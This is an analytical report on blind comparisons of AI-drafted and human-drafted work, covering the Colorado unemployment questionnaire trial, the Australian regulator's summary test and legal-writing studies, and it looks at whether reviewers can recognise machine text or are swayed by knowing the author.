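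It is also unclear how much people influenced the machine drafts. In normal use, the adjudicator picks topics and can add instructions before the model writes. The researchers describe the machine drafts as the model's work alone, but they also take the comparison with assisted drafts to show that adjudicators improved on the model's "initial drafts". If the machine drafts were those initial drafts, a person had already steered them, and a fully automatic version might do worse.

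### Eight satisfied adjudicators

In a survey, all eight adjudicators called the tool very or somewhat useful. Six said they would use it regularly and the other two sometimes. Five rated its draft questions very good or excellent. An agency that had relied on this survey would probably have bought the tool.

Their answers to more specific questions were less enthusiastic and closer to the measured results. Only half believed that the tool saved time. Four said it often or sometimes helped them find topics they might have missed, and the other four said it rarely did. All eight thought it was important to edit the drafts. One wrote, "I think the tool is pretty cool overall," but doubted that it saved much time. An agency that cannot run a trial would learn more by asking staff what they had to correct than whether they found the software useful.

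The adjudicators may still have had good reasons for liking it. Starting from a draft could be less tiring than searching a spreadsheet of old questions, even if it takes as long, and neither the timing nor the reviews measured effort. Their ratings may also be more favorable than those of ordinary staff, because managers chose the participants partly for their interest.

The tool's public reputation is now better than the trial results support. It won the Rising AI Pilot category of an award from the Center for Civic Futures, a nonprofit that promotes responsible AI in government. According to Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool*, the center singled out the project's commitment to evidence and evaluation. That praise is deserved, but the announcement omits the evaluation's findings. Arnold Ventures, one of the project's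 funders, suggests in *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims* that "a tool that speeds up unemployment decisions" in Colorado could help other states. But the trial did not measure how long decisions took, and the time saved on drafting was indistinguishable from zero.

### Better than whom?

How well the model performed depends on which human drafts it is compared with. Reviewers preferred its drafts to those the agency had actually sent by 54 percent to 31 percent, and preferred the trial adjudicators' unaided drafts to those the agency had sent by 56 percent to 26 percent. Excluding ties, the model won about 64 percent of its comparisons with the agency's past drafts, and the unaided adjudicators won about 69 percent. Having eight adjudicators write drafts in a trial without AI improved on past practice at least as much as using the model did.

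Suppose an agency introduced the tool and compared the new questionnaires only with the old ones. Magesh and colleagues do not report this comparison, but assisted drafts were about as good as unaided ones, so they would presumably have beaten the historical drafts by about as much as the unaided drafts did. The agency or its vendor could then truthfully announce that questionnaires had improved since the software arrived, even though the same staff would have done about as well without it.

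Magesh and colleagues write that the model "significantly outperformed" the historical questionnaires, but their p-value was 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The percentages correspond to 49 wins, 28 losses and 13 ties. If the 77 verdicts with a preference were independent, the p-value would be about 0.02. The researchers' test is stricter because it allows for similarity between drafts by the same people, and it also accounts for the strength of each preference. A design effect of 2, meaning that this similarity doubled the variance, would raise the p-value to roughly 0.1. The model was probably better than past practice, but 90 comparisons are too few to be sure.

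Past practice is also a weak benchmark. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports an error rate of 29 to 33 percent on the federal quality measure for unemployment decisions, counting procedural faults such as an inadequate explanation. Magesh and colleagues note that adjudicators under time pressure may send vague or ungrammatical questions. The model had learned from corrected text, so some of its advantage may come from clean prose, which a simple editing program could supply. Magesh and colleagues could have tested this by adding grammar-corrected versions of the historical questionnaires to the comparison.

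An agency needs both human standards. Historical drafts show whether a new system as a whole, including its staff and working conditions, produces better questions than claimants used to get. Unaided drafts written under the same conditions show how much of the improvement is due to the software, which an agency has to know before paying for it.

### Why the unaided drafts were so good

Magesh and colleagues suggest three reasons why a model that beat past practice did not help the adjudicators in the trial. The participants may have been more expert than the average adjudicator. They had no backlog to clear, and the prototype showed the relevant information on one screen. They may also have taken more care because they knew somebody would study their work (the Hawthorne effect).

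Each of these factors would make unaided trial drafts better than historical ones, so the reviewers' preference for the unaided drafts can't show which was responsible, as the researchers acknowledge. How much each contributed matters a great deal to an agency. If the display on one screen accounts for most of the improvement, the agency needs a better display and no language model. If expertise does, the tool might be worth giving to new staff. If the adjudicators took more care because they were being observed, the improvement would fade once they returned to ordinary work, while the model's drafts would stay the same.

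The researchers could have used the agency's records to test the role of expertise, but they excluded claims that any of the eight participants had originally handled. If they had kept some, one participant could have redrafted a claim that another had handled under ordinary conditions. Both drafts would then have come from the selected group, so if the new draft still won by as much, expertise could hardly be the reason.

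Working conditions are easy to vary. Adjudicators could face a quota in only some weeks, or draft in the agency's usual case system instead of the prototype. The Hawthorne effect is harder to isolate. People usually get used to being observed, so a decline in unaided drafts over the weeks would be a sign of the effect. In this trial, though, adjudicators could work at their own pace after the fifth week, which might also explain any change.

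The researchers conclude that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator under ideal conditions and would therefore probably improve quality during a surge in claims. The first conclusion conflicts with another of their results, because reviewers who directly compared adjudicators' unaided trial drafts with the model's favored the adjudicators. The paper's main text gives no percentages for this comparison.

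The prediction about surges is still plausible. Hurried staff facing a backlog might write questionnaires like the historical ones, and the model seems to write better ones. But staff would also be editing the model's drafts in a hurry, and the trial provides no evidence on how good the results would be, because its adjudicators had time to edit properly.

### Consistency between adjudicators

A claimant's benefits should not depend on which adjudicator gets the file, so Magesh and colleagues looked for signs that the tool makes adjudicators' work more alike, and report that it may. They divided the adjudicators by whether they said in the survey that the tool "often" helped them find new topics. Of the eight adjudicators, two said it did, five answered "rarely" or "sometimes", and one is unaccounted for.

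The two adjudicators who often found new topics asked 1.1 more questions on average when they used the tool (p=0.01). In 96 comparisons for this pair, reviewers strongly preferred the assisted drafts (p<0.001). Reviewers had strongly favored the other adjudicators' drafts over the pair's unassisted ones, but that preference disappeared when the pair used the tool. For the other five adjudicators, the tool made no detectable difference to quality.

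The small p-values make this finding look firmer than it is, because they reflect only how consistently reviewers judged the drafts of two adjudicators. A hundred more verdicts on the same two would make the estimate for them more precise, but would provide no evidence about adjudicators in general. No adjudicator drafted the same claim both with and without the tool, so reviewers compared these two adjudicators' drafts with those of colleagues. Over the whole trial, strong and weak drafters should appear about equally often with and without the tool, but the result for only two adjudicators depends heavily on which colleagues they were compared with.

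The division was based on the adjudicators' opinions of the tool after they had used it. The survey contained ten rating questions, any of which could have split the group, and the researchers do not say they chose this one in advance. An agency cannot use the result to decide who should get the software, because it learns who finds new topics only after they have tried it. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool may help less experienced staff, but the survey question was not about experience, and elsewhere they describe all eight adjudicators as relatively experienced.

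Still, it makes sense that someone who tends to overlook topics would gain more from a list of them than someone who does not. A proper test would recruit new adjudicators, measure the quality of their unaided work, and then check whether the weakest improve most in a second set of claims. It would need a comparison group that never gets the tool, since weak early results tend to improve by chance. It would also have to follow cases to the decision. Adjudicators who ask similar questions may still decide differently, and if they all rely on the same list, they may all miss the same topic.

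### Results the paper does not give

The researchers stratified their sample by race, ethnicity, gender and preferred language, but they report no results by demographic group. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the model drafted worse questions for some claimants than for others, or whether adjudicators corrected such differences. With 200 claims, the figures for smaller groups would have been very imprecise, but they could still have revealed a large problem, such as poor questions for people who had asked for correspondence in Spanish.

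There is also no figure for agreement between reviewers. With two assisted and two unaided drafts per claim, 200 claims allow 800 pairings of an assisted draft with an unaided one, and the reviewers made 750 such comparisons. They may have judged most pairs only once, which would leave few pairs with two verdicts to compare. Careless or erratic reviewers could make two unequal kinds of draft look equal. But the same reviewers had clear preferences in other comparisons, such as between assisted and machine drafts, so erratic judgment is unlikely to be the whole reason the tool showed no benefit.

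Magesh and colleagues hid the drafts' origins from the reviewers but do not report checking whether the blinding worked. Reviewers may have recognized some drafts, since spelling mistakes would point to a hurried adjudicator and a decision to ask no questions presumably had to come from a person. Recognition matters most in comparisons involving machine drafts, where a reviewer's attitude to software could affect the result. The comparison between assisted and unaided drafts is less open to this bias because an adjudicator finalized both.

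The limits the researchers do state concern the participants and the setting. There were only eight adjudicators, the agency did not choose them at random, and they tested a prototype without the deadlines of daily work. Magesh and colleagues think the results may underestimate the tool's benefits, since experienced staff need less help. But adjudicators with an interest in the tool and time to edit may also have used it better than most of their colleagues would.

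They propose that future studies measure how many rounds of questions a claim needs, how long it takes to reach a decision and how often someone appeals. The trial could not measure these because its questionnaires were never sent. A reviewer can judge whether a question covers the right topic, but if a claimant misunderstands it, her answer will be no use to the adjudicator and the agency will have to write to her again.

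## Blind comparisons in other agencies and professions

Two years before the Colorado results appeared, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the country's corporate regulator, ran a smaller blind comparison to find out whether a language model could summarize public submissions for its staff. It hired Amazon Web Services to run the test from 15 January to 16 February 2024, and the software did much worse than the human writers. Several later comparisons, mainly in law, have favored newer models, but none involved a binding decision.

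### Summaries for the Australian regulator

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) compared AI and human summaries of submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. The team tried several models and chose Meta's Llama2-70B as the most promising. The model had to summarize each submission, focusing on mentions of ASIC, recommendations and calls for more regulation, and give page references. Ten ASIC employees of varying seniority did the same task with similar instructions, according to an article by the news site Crikey that appears in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. Five ASIC employees then scored the summaries without being told that software had written some of them.

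Accounts of the number of submissions range from five to about 50. FST's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster* reported that Graham Jefferson, who led ASIC's digital work, told a Senate committee in May 2024 that there were about 50. Crikey reported five after ASIC had answered the committee's questions in writing and released the trial report. The Parliament of Australia's list of papers, *Additional Documents*, dates the written answer to 5 July.

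Five is more likely to be the number of submissions in the scored comparison, because it comes from an account of the written report. Jefferson may have been counting everything the team ran through the model. The staff's summaries beat the model's on every submission, but if five is right, the sample was so small that this could be chance. With two equally good authors, one of them would win all five about one time in 16. The size of the gap between the scores is better evidence that the staff's summaries were better.

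Each of the five criteria was worth up to 15 points. *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* (Wright, 2024) gives the scores for three of them, and subtracting these from the totals gives the combined score for the other two.

| Criterion | Maximum | Staff | Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence and consistency | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Mentions of ASIC, with context | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Recommendations on conflicts of interest | 15 | 8 | 5 |
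| Length, and references to more regulation | 30 | 26 | 15 |
| Total | 75 | 61 (81%) | 35 (47%) |

The criterion on mentions of ASIC accounts for 10 of the 26 points by which the staff outscored the software. The trial report called finding such references in a long document a "notoriously hard task" for this kind of model. Without that criterion, the staff would still have led by 77 percent to 50 percent. The staff earned only 8 of 15 points for recommendations, so even the better summaries were mediocre in that respect.

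interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good* quotes the reviewers' comments at length, and the faults they describe would matter in any case file. For one submission, the human summary stated that there were no references to ASIC, while the model's summary included analysis that did not come from the document. Elsewhere the model misidentified legal professional privilege as a conflict of interest, and it opened one summary with a minor recommendation about government procurement. It also listed recommendations from an attachment as if they came from the submission itself. One reviewer called a summary "wordy and pointless". The reviewers generally agreed that such summaries could create more work, because staff would have to check the facts or go back to the original.

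According to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024), three of the five reviewers said, after learning that AI was involved, that they had suspected an AI trial. People easily overestimate what they knew before they were told. The reviewers may also have suspected AI without recognizing which summaries it wrote. If they had recorded a guess for each summary before the disclosure, ASIC could have calculated a blinding index.

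Hiding AI's involvement from reviewers entirely goes further than ordinary blind review, in which they know that software wrote some of the drafts. An agency can hide it only once or twice with the same staff, and doing so becomes almost impossible after the agency has announced that it uses AI.

AWS had conflicting commercial interests in the outcome. It sells AI services, so it would benefit if agencies thought language models useful, but its own model, Titan, competed with Meta's. The results were bad for Meta's model and did little to promote AI in general. The report stressed that it had tested one model at one point in time, for one kind of task, and ASIC said the team had spent only a week optimizing the model and its instructions. Johnson (2024), in *Government test shows humans far outperforming AI*, quotes its prediction that future models were "highly likely" to do better.

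ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told senators that the model's summary was bland but not misleading, but AWS wrote in its draft report that some of the summaries contained misleading information. A misleading summary can lead an official to a wrong decision rather than just waste their time. The model is now so old that its scores are mainly of historical interest, but an agency testing a newer one could still use the complaints about the summaries as a checklist.

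### Answers to law students

In a much larger test, law professors preferred AI answers to their peers' by three to one. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026), 16 professors in the United States wrote 40 questions of the kind students ask about contract law, then answered them. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions, according to a Reuters report in beSpacific's post of the same title. The professors then compared answers in pairs without knowing whether a colleague or a model had written them.

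Over 2,918 comparisons, the models won 75.33 percent on average and did about as well as the best professor. The professors flagged 3.53 percent of the models' answers and 12.06 percent of their colleagues' as answers that might harm students' learning, for instance by misleading them. The researchers, from Stanford and other universities, were not testing their own product.

The result is less precise than the number of comparisons suggests, because each professor made about 182 of them. If verdicts by the same professor were correlated at 0.0625, as in the invented agency test, the 2,918 verdicts would carry as much information as about 237 independent ones. The 95 percent interval would then run from roughly 70 to 81 percent, still far above 50, so the professors' preference is not in doubt. How far the result extends to other areas of contract law, let alone to other fields, is less certain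 because there were only 40 questions.

According to Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026), the researchers matched the models' answers to the human ones in length and structure. This rules out the simplest explanation for the preference, that reviewers liked longer or tidier text. It also makes the study hard to compare with the Australian one, where wordiness was a complaint. Better models probably explain much of the reversal between 2024 and 2026, but the tasks also differed. The professors judged short answers to self-contained questions, whereas Llama2 had to find scattered references in long documents.

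### Case solutions, judgments and professional work

German law examinations come closer to official decisions, because students must apply the law to the facts of a case and write out their reasoning. A good answer states the legal rule, defines its elements, shows which facts meet each element, and concludes. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on such cases and compared them with people. They warn that fluent writing can hide a missing step between the rule and the facts. An authority that leaves out this step in a refusal has probably breached its duty to give reasons.

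Nagl and colleagues collected human solutions to 15 new cases, mostly from law students, under a two-hour time limit. All participants could use statutes, legal databases and the internet, and for randomly assigned cases they could also use any language model. The researchers then chose one unaided, one assisted and one machine solution for each case, 45 in total. Three reviewers graded each solution against a fixed rubric without knowing its source. The human solutions came from participants of middling expertise, so the software was compared with typical law students, not experienced officials.

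The language model GPT-5.4-mini graded all 12 models in the comparison, and its grades tracked the blind human grades fairly closely (a correlation of 0.76). On the 15 new cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 averaged 67 to 69 points out of 100 and passed at least 93 percent of the time. On 581 cases from a law journal, they averaged 59 to 62 points and passed 76 to 83 percent of the time. GPT-5.4-mini was one of the 12 models, so it also graded its own work, but the ranking stayed stable when five other models did the grading.

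Nagl and colleagues also report that assisted student solutions were measurably better than unaided ones. In Colorado, the adjudicators' tool did not detectably improve the quality of their work. The two results are compatible because students have more to gain from help than experienced staff do, and because the students could choose among the best commercial models, while the adjudicators had a small one.

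*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) extended the comparison to draft judgments. Respondents rated judgments by chatbots and human experts, including their findings, reasoning and orders. The chatbots did better in important respects, and Claude 3, an older Anthropic model, was the most successful at passing for human. The study is mainly useful for its format, since an agency cannot tell from an average rating whether the orders in a judgment were lawful.

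Beyond law, the best-known blind comparison is GDPval, a study by OpenAI, which sells the kind of product it tested. Patwardhan and colleagues tested seven models, and the best performer, Claude Opus 4.1 from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, matched or beat the professionals in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI therefore did not rig the test in favor of its own models, but it still benefits from the message that AI is approaching professional quality. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting, an advantage that would mostly disappear in an agency where every letter follows the same template.

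OpenAI's models improved at a roughly steady rate from one release to the next, so these 2025 results probably understate what current models can do. Newer scores on the same tasks are not always comparable. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), for example, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite instead of professionals to compare the models' work with the experts'. It hid who had produced each piece of work and balanced the order of presentation, but a win means that another model preferred the work.

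People still win some recent comparisons. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), a platform for assessing reviews of scientific literature, experts ranked human drafts first in a comparison that included GPT-5.2. A literature review must combine many sources, as must an official's summary of a long and contradictory file. The benefits of using AI also depend on the task. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports that people using generative AI to find information in complex documents did 17 percent better work than a control group and were 34 percent faster. On a data analysis task, their work was 12 percent worse. An agency that finds software useful for summarizing medical reports should therefore test it separately on calculating a claimant's earnings.

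The cardiology trial by He and colleagues resembles officials' work more closely than these comparisons do, because the cardiologists finalized each estimate instead of only grading it. But each draft was a single percentage, which a cardiologist can change in seconds, while an official who finds a gap in three pages of reasons may have to rethink the whole decision.

### From an examination answer to a benefits decision

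An agency could adopt parts of these designs almost unchanged, such as matching the length of drafts or grading them against a pass mark. It would also need several graders per draft. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams. The highest and lowest grades for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. The results are harder to apply to agencies than the methods. Suppose a state agency has to decide whether a woman qualifies for unemployment benefits after quitting a warehouse job because, she says, the shelving was unsafe.

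A contracts professor can reward an answer that explains both sides of a difficult question. Sarath Sanga, a co-author of the professors' study, said that in law "two opposing arguments can both be good." But the agency has to grant or refuse the warehouse worker's claim under a particular statute, and an appeal body can overturn its decision. Good reasoning does not guarantee the right outcome. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, found almost no relationship between the quality of a model's reasoning and whether its predicted outcome matched the court's.

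The German results support the same conclusion. On 531 short legal questions, the three leading models averaged 80 to 83 points out of 100, but gave the wrong yes-or-no answer 17 to 21 percent of the time. They had no search tools, so a system with access to the statutes might do better. Still, a benefits agency could not accept a ruling with the wrong outcome, even if the rest of it earned good marks.

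An official's decision also has to fit the agency's guidance and earlier appeal rulings. Law professor Eric Posner makes a similar point about judges in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Courts work within hierarchies and respond to one another, which he thinks would be difficult to replicate artificially. If a test gives the software only the statute and the file, it may do worse than a caseworker who knows how the appeal body treats safety complaints. The agency could correct this by giving both the same guidance and rulings.

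Examination cases usually contain all the facts needed to solve them, but the warehouse worker's claim may omit what was wrong with the shelving or whether she complained to her manager. The right response is to ask her. Afane and colleagues found that models given ordinary instructions usually decided incomplete unemployment cases anyway. Llama2 made a similar error in the Australian trial when it invented analysis to fill a gap that the human summary reported.

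If a test uses only complete files, neither the caseworker nor the software can make this mistake. Software could win such a test and still decide the warehouse worker's claim by guessing. The agency should therefore include some files as they stood before fact-finding was finished, and accept "not enough information to decide" as a correct draft. Reviewers would also need instructions to reward that answer, because a confident ruling may look more helpful than a request for more details.

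The consequences of a mistake differ too. A student who gets a poor answer can ask again, but a wrongful refusal could leave the warehouse worker without income while she appeals. A preference share does not reflect this difference. Suppose software wins 75 of 100 comparisons, the same share as the models in the professors' study, because it writes more clearly. If five of its drafts wrongly refuse benefits and only one of the caseworkers' drafts does, the agency would have five times as many wrongful refusals if it used the software. The professors' flags for harmful answers are a better precedent than their preferences. An agency could have reviewers flag every draft that would wrongly deny or reduce a benefit, whether or not it won its comparison.

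Reviewers inside an agency may not know what a recipient needs either. *Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025) asked 220 citizens to rate six replies each from a set of civil servants' messages, some of which GPT-4o had made more polite, empathetic and clear. Asking recipients is a sensible addition to expert review, but these citizens were imagining themselves in someone else's position and had not lost anything. The warehouse worker might care less about a sympathetic tone than about learning which evidence was missing and how long she has to appeal.

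Time pressure affects both the human drafts and their reviewers. The German participants had up to two hours per case, which officials with a backlog may not have. As the Colorado trial suggested, software that does no better than caseworkers in an unhurried test may still improve on what the agency normally sends out.

Hurried reviewers may also miss more errors. The professors compared short answers in their own subject, whereas the official responsible for the warehouse worker's claim has to check a draft against her statement, the employer's reply and perhaps a safety inspection report. An agency could measure the effect of haste by giving half its reviewers their usual time per case and the other half as long as they need, then comparing how many planted errors each group finds.

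## What changes when reviewers know or guess the author

To hide who wrote a draft, an agency has to keep having people write some of the drafts, give all drafts the same layout, and keep the record of who wrote each one secret. This is worth doing only if reviewers would judge a draft differently when they knew its author, and only if they can't tell from the text who wrote it.

### The same text under two labels

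The most direct test gives people identical text and changes only the name of its author. Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, did this with an acknowledgment of debt, a short legal document in which a debtor confirms what they owe. They wrote two versions without AI, one of about 200 words and a more detailed one of about 250. Of the 75 lawyers and law students who took part, 39 saw the shorter version labeled as AI-generated and the longer one as human-crafted. The other 36 saw the labels reversed. These are the average marks for correctness, out of five:

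| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Longer document | 4.87 | 4.44 |
| Shorter document | 4.50 | 4.00 |

The AI label lowered each document's score by 0.4 to 0.5 points, about as much as being the shorter document did. Thirty-five participants rated the document with the human label as more correct, 7 favored the one with the AI label, and 33 rated them equal. Among the practicing lawyers, 14 favored the human label and 5 the AI label. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6 percent of the time, so the evidence for lawyers is weaker than for the whole group.

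Participants who commented on the legal requirements all said the documents met them. The label therefore seems to have affected scores for qualities such as completeness and clarity more than opinions on whether the document was valid. The survey may have exaggerated the effect, because it asked participants to score "the AI-generated document", which drew attention to the label. Harasta and colleagues ran the survey in early 2024, about 14 months after ChatGPT's release, and lawyers who now use such tools every day may react differently.

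Teachers in Greece made the opposite mistake. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed them identical student work with a deliberately wrong score and told them that either a person or AI had given it. According to the technology site Silicon Canals, 1,339 teachers took part, and in one exercise the student got four of five parts right, which was worth eight points, but the score was five. The teachers could see everything they needed to correct the score. They were more likely to let an unfairly harsh grade stand if they thought AI had given it, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. An official who let a machine's wrongful refusal stand would make the same kind of mistake, with worse consequences.

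Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study algorithms in public sector decisions, gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the expert, so hiding the source would not have protected that teacher.

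Members of the public can distrust machine text and still be persuaded by it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust, whether or not people had already suspected it. But Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* that labeling messages about public policy as AI-generated did not make them less convincing to 1,601 Americans. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* that these messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average and that most participants believed the labels.

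The lawyers and the teachers fit a pattern in which people mark machine text down when they grade it and defer to it when they have to make a decision, but consumers apparently do not. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, the American Marketing Association's summary of a meta-analysis, reports a strong preference for human advice in decisions. An agency therefore cannot predict which way its own reviewers will lean, so it cannot correct an open review by adding a few points to the machine's score. It has to hide the author or measure the effect on its own staff.

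Learning who wrote a draft can also change a judgment that someone has already made. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert writers who had preferred a machine's text in a blind comparison began to question their criteria for good writing once they knew its source. A benefits reviewer who had rewarded a draft for being thorough could likewise decide it was padded after learning that a machine wrote it. This is another reason to lock verdicts before revealing who wrote the drafts.

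### How caseworkers use a chatbot's advice

Much of the research on officials and AI measures reliance, meaning how far people follow advice they know comes from a machine. Such findings are easily mistaken for evidence about labels. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food assistance but do not decide the applications. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the program's rules.

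A control group of 31 caseworkers worked alone and got 49 percent of the questions right on average. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53 to 100 percent. Caseworkers with a poor chatbot (53 to 73 percent accurate) got 57 percent right. Those with a medium one (80 to 93 percent) got 73 percent, and those with a very good one (96 to 100 percent) got 76 percent. Copying every suggestion from the very good chatbot would have earned them at least 96 percent.

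The results for individual questions show both kinds of mistake. They cover the 35 questions where at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Difficulty | Number of questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 11 | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 20 | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Most caseworkers answered the easy questions correctly on their own, but accuracy dropped when the chatbot suggested a wrong answer. There were only four easy questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but accuracy also fell by more than half on the medium ones. On the hard questions, almost a third of answers were wrong even though the correct answer was on the screen.

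Caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between how accurate they thought it was and how accurate it really was was only 0.04. They said they followed its suggestions about 70 percent of the time, and agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots.

The experiment is strong evidence that a person checking a machine's answers will miss many of its errors. It does not show that people missed the errors because a machine made them. A caseworker who doesn't know whether a retired client can deduct the cost of traveling to a doctor may accept a wrong answer from anyone who sounds sure. In that case, hiding the source from her would achieve little, and training or a better manual would help more. The experiment needed a third group that saw the same suggestions under an experienced colleague's name to separate the two explanations.

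The same limit applies to studies of other professions. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found that police officers followed AI recommendations that matched their own professional judgment, and that adding explanations did not affect their trust. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found, in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, that they disregarded mid-range risk scores and paid attention to extreme ones.

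None of these findings isolates the effect of the author label, but the one about police officers suggests a limit to blinding. A reviewer who accepts whichever draft agrees with her first impression of a case can do so just as easily when she doesn't know who wrote it, and her verdict will look unbiased because the review was blind.

### Who can recognize machine text

Most people, including many professionals, are poor at recognizing machine text. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 of how well people identify machine-made text, images and voices. Seventeen readers of medical school applications distinguished human from machine-written personal statements with 56 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Twenty oral surgeons were 54 percent accurate on full research manuscripts. Sixty-three university lecturers correctly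 identified 57 percent of machine-written academic texts and 64 percent of human ones.

Ramos concludes that people do not reliably identify machine-written text better than chance, but the review's method makes them look somewhat worse than they are. It calculates the margin of error from the number of people in a study, regardless of how many texts each person judged. Two raters of applications to a physical therapy program identified machine-written statements with 97 and 99 percent accuracy, but because there were only two, the review does not count this result as clearly better than chance. If an agency had two such people on its review team, their verdicts would not be effectively blind.

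Accuracy far below 50 percent is also a concern. In one study in the review, 20 language instructors correctly identified machine translations only 28 percent of the time. They could apparently tell human and machine translations apart but mixed up which was which. If benefits reviewers made the same mistake and disliked machine writing, they would systematically mark down their colleagues' drafts.

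Experience with language models seems to make the biggest difference to how well readers can tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read nonfiction articles, half written by people and half by models. Four who rarely or never wrote with language models recognized 57 percent of the machine articles but also attributed about half of the human ones to a machine. Five who often used models for writing recognized 93 percent of the machine articles and misattributed about 4 percent of the human ones. The less experienced readers were nearly as confident as the frequent users. The majority verdict of the five frequent users was wrong on one of 300 articles. Instructing the model to paraphrase its text or write more like a person did not fool the majority.

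Those models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to recognize. One of the five experienced readers, who took informal writing as a sign of a human author, identified only 17 percent of the articles by the newest model in the test, OpenAI's o1-pro. But as officials use language models more at work, more of them will resemble the experienced group. An agency should ask its reviewers how often they write with such tools, because a team average can hide a few people who recognize nearly every machine draft.

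Reviewers' expectations also matter. In one small experiment in Ramos's review, 21 women chatted with a partner who might be a person or a program. Those who knew beforehand that it might be a program correctly judged which it was 85 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the others. Blind reviewers normally know that software wrote some of the drafts, so they are like the women who were warned. Reviewers who get no warning, as in the Australian summary trial, may still become suspicious.

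Long sessions may make recognition harder. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that 1,054 people could not reliably distinguish machine-written news from human news, and that accuracy fell after about 30 items. Participants made only 2.2 judgments each on average, so the evidence for this decline must come from the few who made many more. If officials' accuracy declines in the same way, an agency that asks for guesses only at the end of a long day will underestimate how many authors its reviewers recognized in the morning.

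### Cues that a template can and cannot remove

*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) lists the cues that readers mention in earlier research, including structure and formatting, grammar and polish, and signs of a personal voice, such as feelings or anecdotes. Some cues are misleading. For example, the inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study took fancy words and a neutral tone as signs of a machine. In a benefits office this would make them suspect nearly everything, because official letters are neutral by design. The experienced readers looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial", and for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do.

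A fixed template can remove several of these cues. If every letter has the same headings and closing paragraph, reviewers can't identify the author from the order of sections or the ending. A word limit removes length as a cue. But these features can also contribute to a draft's quality. In Harasta and colleagues' experiment, 34 participants rated the longer document as more correct and nine chose the shorter one, although both met the legal requirements. The longer document explained the origin of the debt in more detail. Cutting it to 200 words might have made the two indistinguishable by removing the details that participants valued.

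Suppose a worker says she quit because her employer did not pay her for overtime. The machine draft lists the missing payments from her payslips week by week, with the page of the file for each. In the other draft, the caseworker writes that the payslips "support the claim". A template with a three-line box for evidence would make these drafts look much alike, and reviewers might then rate them equal. The employer would lose the list of payments that he could check against his own records when deciding whether to appeal.

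The agency should standardize only what its real letters standardize, such as the letterhead, headings and notice of appeal rights. If the real letters have a three-line box, the test should too, because the machine's extra detail would not fit in practice either. Otherwise the authors should decide how much evidence to discuss and in what order, even if this lets some reviewers recognize them. An agency that is unsure about a strict template can use it for half the pairs. If the machine's lead disappears in that half, someone can read the original drafts to see whether the template removed decoration or substance.

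Even a strict template may not hide every sign of authorship. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned half of them that a detection tool would scan their work. Other people then compared pieces in pairs and chose the warned writer's piece as the one "written by a human" 54 percent of the time, although none of the text features Tabach measured, such as vocabulary and sentence structure, distinguished the two groups. With only 21 writers, the result could come from a few unusual pieces. Still, an agency cannot assume that drafts of equal length and similar vocabulary will look alike to a reader.

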